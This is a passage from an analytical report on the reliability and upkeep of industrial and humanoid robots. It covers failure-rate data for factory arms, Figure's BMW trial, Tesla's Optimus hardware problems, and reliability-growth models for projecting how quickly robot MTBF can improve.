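Majid and Fudzin also recommended that the plant replace its worst robot by the end of the fifth year of their comparison. Keeping it for the sixth year would cost 825,000 Malaysian ringgit, while a new robot would cost about 766,000 a year at its cheapest. A robot can therefore be worth replacing while it is still available more than 99% of the time.

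One car-parts supplier's reported failure rate is close to what robot makers claim. *Predictive Monitoring of Welding Robots*, an account by the software vendor Predictronics of its own work, describes a company with over 300 robots and 25 to 30 robot failures a year. At 5,000 working hours per robot per year, that is an MTBF of at least 50,000 to 60,000 hours. But Predictronics attributes all of these failures to motors, so it may not have counted other kinds. More than half of the failed motors needed replacing during production, when a stoppage costs most.

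Surveys of robot users give much lower figures. In a Canadian survey from 2000, which the *Review* summarises, the most common MTBF was 500 to 1,000 hours. Most companies needed one to four hours for a repair, though many repairs took more than ten. The users named software failures, human error and faulty circuit boards as the main causes. Only a little over half of the companies kept reliability and safety records, so some answers may have been guesses.

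An older Japanese study had a similar result. Jones (1986), in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, reports that three-quarters of the robots in that study had a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours or less, and that more than a quarter failed at least once every 100 hours. Jones had the figures only second-hand, without the number of robots or the period covered. Robot arms have also improved a great deal since then.

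| Robots | What counted as a failure | MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese robots, early 1980s | Unclear | 1,000 or less for 75% of robots |
| Canadian users' robots, 2000 | Included software and human error | Most often 500–1,000 |
| Car plant's paint shop, seven years | Robot breakdowns | 5,300–21,000 |
| 300 robots on a Toyota line | Robot defects | About 30,000 |
| Over 300 robots at a car-parts supplier | Motor failures | At least 50,000–60,000 |
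| Makers' claims | Usually not stated | 40,000–100,000 |

The highest figures in the table are about a hundred times the lowest. Age and maintenance explain some of the gap, but differing definitions of failure probably explain more. If a robot stops every 750 hours for any reason but has a hardware failure only every 30,000 hours, it stops 40 times for each hardware failure. Its maker and its owner could then correctly quote very different figures. Counting only hardware failures, 5,000 to 30,000 hours between failures seems a fair range for robot arms in car plants, and the makers' claims look attainable but optimistic.

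### Why the cell stops when the arm does not

To do useful work, an arm needs the other equipment in its cell, which includes a gripper or other tool, sensors, cables, conveyors, clamps that hold the workpiece, and barriers that keep people out. Sickler objects to the makers' claims mainly because they cover only the arm. He says that something else, such as a conveyor, a faulty sensor or a paint gun, causes 80% of cell stoppages. Three-quarters of these problems take no more than 12 minutes to fix.

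Sickler says his data came from more than 400 factories, and Formic describes a survey of 400 factory owners. Both probably draw on a much smaller and older study, *Imaging technology for robot maintenance and calibration* (Starr, Kennedy and Wynne, 1994), which used fault records for over 400 robots from five makers. The robots did welding, sealing and handling jobs in the car industry. Robots caused 20% of the downtime on automated lines. Positional faults accounted for 45% of that share, and faults in the drives, which include the motors, gears and bearings, accounted for 25%. Sickler gives the same three percentages.

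If Sickler's figures came from there, they describe machines from the 1970s and 1980s, some of them hydraulic. The general point probably still holds, because arms have become far more reliable since then, and their share of downtime should now be smaller unless the surrounding equipment has improved just as quickly. The *Review* also names grippers, tools, sensors and wiring as the least reliable parts of a robot system, partly because engineers often build them specially for one job.

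Sickler also says, on weaker evidence, that the average robot cell is out of action 12% of the time and stops every 87 minutes. Formic repeats the 12%, and both credit the *International Journal of Performability Engineering* without naming an article. Without a known sample or period, the figure can't be used to estimate downtime. Even if the figure were right, the average stop would last only 12 minutes, so most stops would be quick fixes, not major repairs.

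A recent study of a single cell gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, examined a spot-welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier, using records from 2020 to 2022. They list 460 maintenance faults:

| Type of fault | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Welding (water faults, worn electrode tips, weak, missing or misplaced welds) | 235 | 51% |
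| Clamps, part sensors, stuck parts and the safety light curtain | 175 | 38% |
| Robot stuck | 50 | 11% |

A robot can get stuck without being broken, so hardware failures of the arm may have made up even less than 11%. The cell was still available only 70% to 72% of the time, while the supplier needed 97%. The reason is unclear, because the downtime that Alaka and colleagues list adds up to only 77 hours in three years, far too little to explain such low availability. Their figures for the share of each type of fault are probably more trustworthy than their measurements of lost time.

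Making robot arms more reliable can therefore help a factory only to a limited extent. If a line is down 10% of the time and its robots cause a fifth of that downtime, eliminating robot failures would still leave it down 8% of the time. The owner would also still pay people to clean, adjust and repair everything around the robots.

Some of the downtime attributed to the robots themselves is not caused by broken hardware. The positional faults that Starr and colleagues reported showed up as collisions, scrapped work and unplanned reprogramming. Sickler adds that a knock to the equipment can put a robot out of position, and that maintenance staff sometimes edit its program to compensate, which causes more stoppages later.

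Some positional faults do give warning before a robot fails. Starr and colleagues used a video camera to measure how exactly robots about 15 years old returned to the same point. A healthy robot's positions varied by less than a millimetre. Another robot's error grew from about two millimetres to three over an afternoon, then reached nearly ten, and the robot failed. The camera measurements gave useful warning, but only a few hours before the failure.

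Repairs take much longer when the arm itself breaks. The *Review* notes that a factory's own staff can easily fix grippers, sensors and wiring, but when a critical part of the robot fails, the maker's technicians have to repair it, which can take days. Much of that time may be spent waiting. Jones cites a study of 35 computer-controlled machine tools in their first year, in which a failure stopped a machine for about 25 hours on average and the repair took a third of that time.

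### What maintenance costs factories

Even for the United States, the figures on how much factories spend on maintenance and repair are poor. In the NIST report on maintenance, Thomas found that American manufacturers spent $50 billion on it in 2016. That figure covers only work they bought from other firms, including repairs to buildings. It leaves out the wages of their own technicians and the materials those technicians used. There is also very little national data on downtime.

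Published estimates of maintenance costs range from 15% to 70% of the cost of the goods a factory produces. Part of the spread arises because some estimates include modifications to equipment as well as upkeep. The studies also cover different countries and industries, and they often measure maintenance against different totals. One puts it at 5.5% of sales on average, with a range of 0.5% to 25%, and another at 37.5% of the total cost of owning a machine. A third, on the chemical industry, puts yearly maintenance at about 2% of the cost of replacing the plant, or up to 5% if the plant is badly managed.

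The chemical-industry figure is the easiest to compare with Todd's maintenance allowance for a humanoid, which was a third of the purchase price each year. That is more than six times the rate of a badly run chemical plant. A robot should need more upkeep than a plant made largely of tanks and pipes, so the gap doesn't show that Todd's allowance is too high, and the allowance doesn't look careless.

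Thomas also cites a Swedish study of manufacturers' maintenance budgets, in which 37% went to maintenance staff's salaries, 32% to spare parts and 19% to outside contractors. If the split were similar for robots, free spare parts would cut the maintenance budget by less than a third. This supports the view that upkeep will not get cheaper as quickly as the robots do.

In another Swedish survey, a master's thesis, downtime took up 13.3% of planned production time and accounted for 23.9% of manufacturing costs. These figures cover factory equipment in general, so they don't apply directly to robots, but they suggest that manufacturers already tolerate a lot of downtime. An employer might accept a robot that is available 90% of the time if the machines around it are no better.

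Thomas estimated that a survey of about 77 manufacturers could produce a usable U.S. national figure, though the number needed might be anywhere from 14 to 140. The survey would have to separate robots from other machinery to determine how much upkeep robots need.

### From fixed arms to robots that move about

We can roughly estimate how often a humanoid would fail from the record of fixed arms. Suppose an arm has six joints and every failure starts in one of them. If the arm fails every 30,000 hours, as at Toyota, each joint fails on average every 180,000 hours. A humanoid with 70 joints of the same quality, 30 in its body and 20 in each hand, would fail about every 2,600 hours. With joints like those in the paint shop, it would fail every 450 to 1,800 hours.

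Todd's humanoid works non-stop for three years, or about 26,000 hours. In that time it would break down about 10 times with Toyota's joints and 14 to 57 times with the paint shop's. If each failure stopped it for 31 hours, it would be available 94% to 99% of the time. The lost time would be a minor problem, but 3 to 19 repairs a year could be a bigger one, depending on what each costs. At $500 per repair (an invented figure), they would add $1,700 to $9,500 a year, and the upper figure is nearly the robot's $10,000 price.

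These estimates are a better guide to what humanoids might achieve after decades of development than to how reliable they are today. Unlike a humanoid, a fixed arm runs on mains power, lifts loads its engineers know in advance, and cannot fall over. A humanoid also needs small, light joints in its hands, which may be much harder to make durable than an arm's large joints. But it might do lighter work than a welding robot.

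Complicated machines can also be harder to repair. Jones describes a survey of 9,410 conventional machine tools, which lost an average of 2% of production time to breakdowns. A later survey of 191 computer-controlled ones found an average of 7.6%. Maintenance staff had more trouble identifying faults in the newer machines and resorted to trial and error, which Jones thinks may partly explain the difference. A humanoid that stumbles could have a worn ankle, a bad sensor or a software fault, and a technician may take a while to find out which.

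Evidence about the equipment around the arm is harder to apply to humanoids. A humanoid could do without some of the clamps and conveyors that often stop a cell, but it would still have sensors and wiring, and its hands would replace the gripper. Without clamps to hold each part in exactly the same place, the robot would also have to cope with crooked or missing parts, so interventions to help the robot would probably replace some of the faults that technicians now fix in the cell. Outside a fence, people and trolleys would also bump into the robot more often, and knocks already put fixed arms out of position.

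## How long general-purpose robots last in real work

Makers of general-purpose robots have published very little about how long their machines last. They are more open about which parts cause problems, often the hands and forearms. By the estimate above, a humanoid with joints as good as those of fixed factory arms would break down every 450 to 2,600 hours. Published trials of humanoids are too short to show whether any of them can run that long between breakdowns.

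### What wears out

Small electric motors spin fast but push weakly, so most joints in a humanoid need gears that trade speed for force. A common choice is the harmonic reducer, in which the motor turns an oval plug that presses the teeth of a thin steel cup against an outer ring. The cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor. If the gear ratio is 100 to 1, one full turn of the joint flexes the cup 200 times. The steel can eventually crack, and worn teeth may make the joint loose and inaccurate first.

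Hands are harder to make durable, because a finger has no room for a strong motor. In Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, motors in the forearm pull the fingers with cables called tendons. Liao and Wang, in *Tesla halts Optimus robot production plans as hardware woes mount*, describe a version with four joints in each of its five fingers and two more in the wrist. *the forearm is the new hand inside*, a newsletter article about Tesla's patents, explains that moving the motors to the forearm makes the hand lighter, which reduces the strain on its tendons and joints in quick movements. But the tendons then have to cross the wrist, which bends and twists all day, and they can fray if they rub there. If a tendon stretches, the finger stops short of its intended position until somebody tightens the tendon or recalibrates the hand. Electrical cables that cross the wrist have to survive the same bending.

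Motors also overheat. A robot's motors must keep pushing even when it is only holding a heavy box still. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the force, so twice the load produces four times the heat, and that heat escapes slowly from a slim forearm. As a rule of thumb, a motor's insulation lasts half as long for every 10°C rise in temperature. The robot can pause to cool down, but then it does less work.

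One ankle and one knee carry the robot's whole weight at each step. The humanoids that worked at a BMW plant in 2025 took about 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours. At that rate, a robot would take about 25 million steps in 26,000 hours. That is light use, at under 1,000 steps an hour, and a robot that carried boxes across a warehouse would walk much more. Falls also put sudden loads on joints that may have been built for walking. Liao and Wang's sources in the Chinese supply chain say that running, jumping and falling all put intense stress on the joints, and that it is hard to make current motors powerful, light and cool enough at once.

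Legged robots also wear out batteries faster. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, Epoch AI, 2026) finds that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones run for 10 to 20. If owners swapped batteries to keep them running around the clock, the legged robot would use about 4,400 charges a year and the wheeled one 440 to 880. An arm on a wheeled base also has no knees or ankles to wear out, but it struggles on slopes and rough ground.

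Working hours are a crude measure of this wear. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) instead adds up how far each joint of a small homemade arm turns, in either direction, during every attempt at a task. This suits gears and tendons better than hours do, but it misses heat and load, since a robot adds nothing to the total while it holds a box without moving. A humanoid's life will therefore depend a lot on its job, and a figure from one job may not apply to another.

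### Figure's humanoids at BMW

The American start-up Figure has published one of the fullest accounts of humanoids in a working factory. Its second model, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* puts the deployment at 11 months, including a period of testing before the robots joined the active assembly line. BMW's account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives ten months.

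The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, where fixed arms welded them. It had two seconds to place the parts to within five millimetres. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and ran for more than 1,250 hours. It loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 cars.

These totals work out at about 72 parts an hour. A full load was three parts, so the robot completed a load every 150 seconds on average, compared with a target of 84 seconds. Figure does not explain the difference, but the robot may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the line.

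Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm must fit many functions into a small space, move the wrist in three directions and get rid of heat. In the Figure 02 robot, it also held a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that moved with the wrist. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

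The redesign is sensible because it removes parts that could fail. It also suggests that electronics and wiring caused more trouble than gears did. That would be unsurprising in new robots, since a badly placed cable can fail within weeks, while a gear may take years to wear out. BMW is now trying Figure 03 in a different job, sorting parts into trolleys for the assembly line, but Torka's account includes no failure figures for either model.

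Figure did not publish most of what a buyer would want to know about upkeep, including the number of hardware failures, the length of repairs and the number of interventions. Its targets were zero interventions per shift and more than 99% of loads placed correctly. At the average rate of 240 loads a shift, the accuracy target would still allow about two bad loads, which the robot would have had to correct itself to meet the intervention target. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that Figure shared no results against any of its targets.

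Figure doesn't say how many robots it used, but Assembly Magazine reports two. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which matches Figure's "six months of daily runtime" if only one robot worked at a time. The other may then have been a spare, which would have kept the line running through breakdowns but meant paying for two robots to do one robot's job.

Neither robot worked long enough to show how it would age. Figure retired all its Figure 02 robots because a better model, Figure 03, had come out. Such early replacement may be usual for a young technology, and it means that evidence about long-term wear will accumulate slowly.

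### What 1,250 hours can prove

If Figure's robots had run for 1,250 hours without a failure, an engineer could say with 95% confidence that their mean time between failures (MTBF) was above 417 hours, but no higher. This is because, if failures are random and the MTBF is 417 hours, the chance of no failures in 1,250 hours is e^(−1,250/417), or 5%. In general, dividing the failure-free hours by three gives the highest MTBF that can be claimed at 95% confidence.

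A mean time between failures (MTBF) of 417 hours is not very good. A robot working ten-hour shifts on weekdays would break down about every eight weeks.

Figure's robots did fail, although "minimal" could mean one failure or ten. The table shows what each number of failures would imply.

| Hardware failures in 1,250 hours | Estimated MTBF (hours) | Lower limit with 95% confidence (hours) |
|---|---|---|
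| 0 | No estimate | 417 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 263 |
| 2 | 625 | 199 |
| 5 | 250 | 119 |
| 10 | 125 | 74 |

The trial can't show whether the robots matched the 450 to 2,600 hours between failures that good factory-arm joints would allow. To demonstrate an average of 2,600 hours, Figure would need about 7,800 hours without a failure, more than six times the length of the trial.

The trial was also too short to reveal wear-out. If the two robots shared the work equally, each ran for about 625 hours, or 26 days of non-stop work, which is less time than Binder's robot takes to pay for itself.

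A bigger fleet would quickly improve the estimate of MTBF. A thousand robots on ten-hour shifts work 10,000 hours in a day, eight times as many as in the BMW trial. But to learn when parts wear out, a maker has to run some robots for a long time, or put joints on a test rig that works them harder than a normal job would.

### Tesla's trouble with Optimus

Tesla has had two kinds of trouble with Optimus, which news reports often mix together. The first is designing and building the robots, especially the hands. This delays the first useful robots, but it should largely end once Tesla has a design its factory can make. The second is that parts wear out. This is a longer-lasting problem, because every owner has to keep replacing them.

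TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) relays a report that Tesla temporarily stopped assembling its Optimus robots in 2025 and built up a stock of part-finished ones, because its engineers could not get a sufficiently human-like hand to work. In April 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed*, chief executive Elon Musk said that the hand in Tesla's recently published patents "ultimately didn't work" and that the company had moved on to a new design.

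By August 2026 Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published on 25 September, reported problems with the hands and with the automated equipment on the production lines. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, adds that parts arrived misaligned on the line and that suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume. Each hand reportedly has more than 100 screws and small components, which people still assemble.

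Some of these manufacturing problems could become maintenance problems. A misaligned gear or an inconsistent part may pass inspection and then fail within weeks, as early faults do in any new machine. A hand with 100 small components would also be slow to take apart for repair.

In mid-June 2025, Tesla paused orders for Optimus parts after building nearly 1,000 robots. Liao and Wang's sources blamed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries. In September 2026, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, citing The Information, that Tesla was struggling to assemble the robot's hands and make them durable. Tesla did not plan to sell the version it was building, and Lambert reports that the commercial version would first have to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

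Most of this comes from anonymous sources. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*, notes that Tesla had not confirmed the details about hands and suppliers, and that the articles all repeat a single report. The articles therefore don't corroborate one another.

Musk gave better evidence on a call with investors the next month. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he listed reliability among the problems Tesla still had to solve, including making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said the reliability of the robot's custom gears was still a concern. Musk agreed about the hand. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and a robot's skin can't heal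 like a person's.

Musk's example of a month is telling, because a company confident that its robots would last several years would have little reason to mention it. He did not say, however, that today's robots last only a month. A month is 730 hours of non-stop work, or about 220 hours of work in ten-hour weekday shifts. Todd assumes 36 months of non-stop work. Company leaders usually have a motive to overstate their product's durability, so this admission deserves more weight than Figure's phrase about minimal failures.

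A warehouse worker's hands can last for decades because skin and tendons repair small amounts of damage overnight, while damage to a robot adds up until somebody replaces the part. One answer is to make the parts that wear easy to change. Tesla is reportedly developing a touch-sensing glove that can be swapped quickly, in place of sensors built into the hand. The glove may wear out just as fast as those sensors, but the owner would have to replace only the glove. It would not help with wear to the tendons and gears inside the hand.

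Tesla's current robots have had little hard use. Most are for testing, training and data collection, and those in its factories do preprogrammed tasks in closely supervised areas. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks to gather data for its AI. If 10,000 of them practised ten hours a day, they would accumulate 100,000 hours daily. This would use up part of the robots' working lives, but within a few months Tesla would know a great deal about what breaks, even if it didn't share the information.

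At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected useful robots in large numbers in the fourth quarter of 2027. According to 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态*, a Chinese news report on the meeting, a million robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers (a type of gearbox), roughly six times what the world makes in a year. Current annual output would therefore be enough for about 170,000 robots, a third of Epoch AI's estimate, though the two figures may not cover the same gearboxes. Wear would make the shortage worse. If reducers lasted two years on average, a million robots would need 7 million replacements a year, about three times current world output. Tesla is developing its own way of making gears, so it will depend less on existing suppliers if that works.

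### Endurance runs and longer deployments

*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), a short article by a technology adviser, summarises public endurance tests that two Chinese companies ran in November 2026. AgiBot put six humanoid robots to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, and four finished. One of the other two could not stock shelves, and the other walked out of the store after it met a full rubbish bin that it couldn't get around. The six robots handled 1,730 tasks in total. Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts in a factory for eight hours. It reported no malfunctions but would not say how many parts they sorted.

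Neither failure in the shop sounds like broken hardware, so both probably called for interventions rather than repairs. The test was mildly encouraging about the hardware. With typical humanoid batteries, each robot that finished probably needed at least six charges or fresh packs.

But the tests were far too short to measure reliability. AgiBot's robots worked for at most 144 hours in total, and Xiaomi's for 16. If no hardware failed in either test, dividing these hours by three gives lower limits of 48 hours and about 5 hours for the mean time between failures. A robot that broke down on average once per week of non-stop work would still have a 39% chance of working for 160 hours without a failure.

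Some simpler robots have worked for much longer. Rivière and Denain describe a wheeled robot with one arm, made by Loki Robotics, which the company says has worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. At five days a week, that is over 1,000 hours, close to the total of the BMW trial. Remote operators had to take over in many unusual situations. DYNA Robotics' folding robot handled more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and in a separate test it folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. These results suggest that robots with arms but no legs can keep working for months, at least with maintenance. Rivière and Denain focused on what robots can do, so they do not report how often anyone repaired these robots.

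Academic laboratories have less reason than companies to hide breakdowns. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, Zhaoyuan Gu describes work with five two-legged robots, including Figure 02, from four makers. Gu concludes that nobody can take hardware reliability for granted, and wants robots that stay cool, survive knocks and falls, work without repeated calibration and come with a dependable supply of spare parts. Presumably the laboratory's robots often lacked these qualities. This is one person's experience, without counts of breakdowns. Researchers also push robots into situations that a factory would avoid, and they tend to have fewer spares and technicians.

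Gu's experiments also show how a weakness in software can damage hardware. A humanoid that Gu had trained in simulation succeeded in 70% of 20 real attempts to pick up a box, 50% of attempts to carry one to another table and 75% of attempts to open a door. The main problems were failed grasps and occasional trips. A failed grasp usually only wastes time, but a trip can end in a fall and a broken wrist. Gu used simulation partly because real practice is risky for a full-size humanoid and repeated attempts could wear it out.

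### How difficult work uses up a robot's life

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 report finds that robots are slow and unreliable at most of the jobs general-purpose machines are supposed to do, which limits how much work an owner gets from a robot before it wears out. The report measures whether robots complete tasks, so it provides no direct evidence about how long they last.

Warehouse picking is the main exception. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots there succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At 100 picks an hour, that is a failure every one to ten hours. The objects vary, but the task is simple and the operator can design the building around the robot. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, reported lower rates on harder tasks. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average on a set that included turning a key in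 a lock. They succeeded 95% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. No robot had assembled flat-pack furniture or cleaned a whole kitchen.

The difference between factories and homes explains only part of the gap. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, even though the connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. But this is one step in a factory that CATL controls. Robots have also improved since February, so the success rates for the harder tasks are probably out of date.

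Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. That works for output per day, but it leaves out the wear from the extra hours. If a robot is four times slower than a person, every hour of human-equivalent work puts four hours of wear on its battery and electronics, and perhaps on its joints. A slow robot may move more gently, which would reduce wear on the gears somewhat.

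The table shows how much human-equivalent work a robot would do over its lifetime at different speeds. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year.

| Useful life (working hours) | At human speed | 4 times slower | 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 (one month non-stop) | 730 | 183 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 26,000 (three years non-stop) | 26,000 | 6,500 | 2,600 |

A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed would replace a little over three years of one person's labour if it lasted three years, and about a month if it lasted a month.

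Failed attempts reduce these figures further, because the joints wear whether or not the task succeeds. In Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment, an arm moving a cube between a table and a tray spent 27% of its working time on failed attempts under one set of rules and 36% under another. The arm was cheap and the experiment lasted only 51 minutes, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. A robot with a 52% success rate probably still spends a large part of its life on failed attempts.

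Better AI would therefore get more work out of the same hardware, even if the gears lasted no longer. It might also let a damaged robot keep working. According to Rivière and Denain, SkildAI's control software can adapt to a jammed motor or a missing limb while the robot is running. With that ability, the repair could wait until the end of the shift.

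## How fast robot reliability can improve

A humanoid that breaks down every few hundred hours today could run much longer between breakdowns in the 2030s, because engineers can remove the faults that stop it. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook based on decades of weapons programmes, says that the first prototypes of a complex new machine always have serious faults that nobody could foresee. Engineers find these faults by running the machines until something breaks. How fast reliability improves therefore depends on how many hours the robots work and how quickly their makers change the design.

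### The Duane model

In the early 1960s, J. T. Duane compared the failure records of several kinds of aircraft equipment under development. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, explains the pattern in them. When Duane plotted the mean time between failures (MTBF) against total operating hours, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell on a straight line. This means that MTBF rises as a power of the accumulated hours:

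M = M₁ × (T ÷ T₁)^α

Here M₁ is the MTBF when the machines have worked T₁ hours in total, and M is the MTBF when they have worked T hours. The exponent α measures how fast reliability grows. If α is 0.4, doubling the hours raises MTBF by 32%, and ten times the hours multiplies it by 2.5.

Each further gain in reliability takes more hours of operation because the most common faults show up first. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an American expert panel's report on defence testing, notes that fixing those faults also brings the largest gains. A robot maker will soon notice a fault that stops each robot every 200 hours, but may need a whole fleet to find one that occurs every 20,000 hours.

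In one of ReliaSoft's examples, a machine fails twice in its first 200 hours of testing and 11 times in 3,000 hours. Its average time between failures (MTBF) rises from 100 hours to 273, which implies an exponent (α) of about 0.37. That average still includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed, so it understates how reliable the machine has become. Dividing the 273-hour average by 1 − α gives a current MTBF of about 430 hours.

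Duane's straight line made no allowance for chance. In the 1970s, L. H. Crow turned it into a statistical model, which the US Army's systems analysis agency, AMSAA, then popularised. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose expected rate changes as the hours accumulate:

failure rate = λ × β × T^(β−1)

The constant λ sets the scale, and β equals 1 − α. The machine is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. Because the model includes chance, an engineer can use it to calculate how uncertain an estimate is.

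### Raising MTBF from 500 hours to 10,000

Duane thought the exponent was about 0.5 for every kind of machine. The Department of Defense calls this unrealistic. In past programmes for equipment whose use is measured in hours or miles, the exponent averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.53.

ReliaSoft lists exponents from 0.24 to 0.65, which depend on how much effort goes into fixing failures. One computer system had an exponent of 0.24, or 0.36 when engineers eliminated every known cause of failure. The exponent also depends on which failures are counted. For aerospace electronics, it was 0.57 counting all malfunctions and 0.65 counting only the relevant ones.

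Suppose a maker's humanoids have worked 100,000 hours in total and have an MTBF of 500 hours. To reach 10,000 hours, MTBF must rise 20-fold. With an exponent of 0.4, the fleet's total hours must grow by a factor of 20^(1/0.4), or about 1,800. That is about 180 million hours, which 45,000 robots would take a year to work at 4,000 hours each. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents.

| Exponent | Multiple of the original hours | Total fleet hours | Robots needed, at 4,000 hours each for a year |
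|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (lowest in the handbook) | 450,000 | 45 billion | 11 million |
| 0.34 (average) | 6,700 | 670 million | 170,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,800 | 180 million | 45,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 40 million | 10,000 |
| 0.53 (highest) | 285 | 28 million | 7,100 |

A small change in the exponent can turn a quick improvement into a very slow one. If Tesla's 10,000 practice robots worked ten hours a day, they would take 13 months to accumulate the 40 million hours needed with an exponent of 0.5. They would need about five years with an exponent of 0.4, and about 18 years with the average of 0.34. Larger fleets would take less time, and Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2030 reach millions of robots a year.

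Starting reliability matters almost as much. If a better first design gave the robots an MTBF of 1,000 hours after their first 100,000 hours of running, instead of 500, they would need 32 million running hours to reach an MTBF of 10,000 hours with an exponent of 0.4, which is more than 80% less.

These figures are illustrations, and they extrapolate the model a long way. The National Research Council's panel opposed using reliability growth models to predict when a machine will reach a target, unless the models have been thoroughly validated for that purpose. It expected such validation to show regularly that the models fail to predict beyond the very near future. Its reasons included that the number of hours tested is often a poor predictor of reliability and that the models generally ignore test conditions.

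### Why more robot hours are not enough

A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) rises only if engineers find out why parts fail, change the design, and check that the change works. A technician who replaces a frayed wrist cable with an identical one gets the robot working again, but the new cable will fray too. To improve a whole fleet, engineers must also fit the redesigned part to the older robots or wait for those robots to retire.

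All of this takes calendar time, and a larger fleet does not shorten every step. The model works best when engineers fix each fault before the machines run much longer. If 45,000 robots run for a year with no changes, the same common faults will appear thousands of times. Many rare faults will appear too, but the maker may not have enough engineers to fix them all. The Department of Defense adds that postponed fixes tend to be less effective, because less testing remains to catch those that don't work or that cause new problems.

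Even a successful fix rarely eliminates a fault. In the department's records, a fix removed about 70% of the failures from the fault it addressed, with averages for whole systems ranging from 55% to 85%. Some faults also go unfixed because they are in bought-in parts or cost too much to correct. These two facts put a ceiling on what one round of fixes can achieve:

highest MTBF = starting MTBF ÷ (1 − share of failures addressed × effectiveness of fixes)

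If engineers address 95% of failures and their fixes are 70% effective, MTBF can rise to at most about three times its starting value. A robot that starts at 500 hours can then reach about 1,500. With the department's most favourable figures, 96% and 85%, it could reach 2,700. In past programmes, the initial MTBF averaged 30% of the mature figure, which fits the threefold limit fairly well.

A 20-fold rise would therefore take about three rounds of redesign, each roughly tripling MTBF. If each round took two years (an invented figure), a maker that started now could finish in the early 2030s. The power law alone sets no upper limit on MTBF, so it can misleadingly suggest that adding robots would be enough to achieve the same rise.

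Redesigns also introduce new faults. The new wiring in the forearm of Figure 03, for example, may have weak points that the old wiring lacked. If the forearm causes half of a robot's failures and a redesign removes 70% of those, the mean time between failures rises by 54%. If the new forearm also adds new faults, at a quarter of the old forearm's failure rate, the gain falls to 29%. A completely new robot may lose more of the reliability gained on its predecessor.

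A new job can have a similar effect. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test a machine first in the cold and then in the heat. Even if they fix every fault they find in the cold, its reliability can still fall in the heat. A humanoid that has learned to load metal parts at BMW will meet different dirt, loads and knocks in a kitchen, so some of its hours in the factory will do little to improve its reliability there.

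The model also omits wear-out. In the worked example, no robot works longer than 4,000 hours. Later failures can go unnoticed for years in a growing fleet because many of its robots are new. If production doubles every year, about half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old.

### Factory arms since the 1970s

Fixed arms provide the best historical evidence on robot reliability. *Designing robots for industrial environments* (1975) concluded that the Unimate, an early factory arm, could average 400 hours between failures and be working 98% of the time. Those figures imply an average stoppage of about eight hours. An arm running 4,000 hours a year would have failed ten times a year, so frequent breakdowns did not make early robots unusable.

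By around 2015, arms in car plants had a mean time between hardware failures of roughly 5,000 to 30,000 hours. That is 12 to 75 times the Unimate's figure from about 40 years earlier, an improvement of 6% to 11% a year. At those rates, a 20-fold rise would take 28 to 47 years. The makers' claims, which Sickler disputes, would imply a much larger gain.

Some of the gain may come from a change in what people counted as a failure, since the Unimate figure may include stops that a modern car plant would not record. User surveys, which tend to count more kinds of failure, show no clear progress between the Japanese study of the early 1980s and the Canadian one of 2000. Robot arms almost certainly became more reliable, but it is hard to tell whether the improvement was closer to 10-fold or 70-fold.

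Toyota's experience suggests how robot owners can help improve reliability. *The robot reliability design and improvement method and the advanced Toyota production system* (Sakai and Amasaka, 2007) describes a method Toyota used in its factories worldwide. Engineers analysed robot defects statistically, then used the results to screen components, improve designs and estimate how long parts would last. The robots lasted longer as a result.

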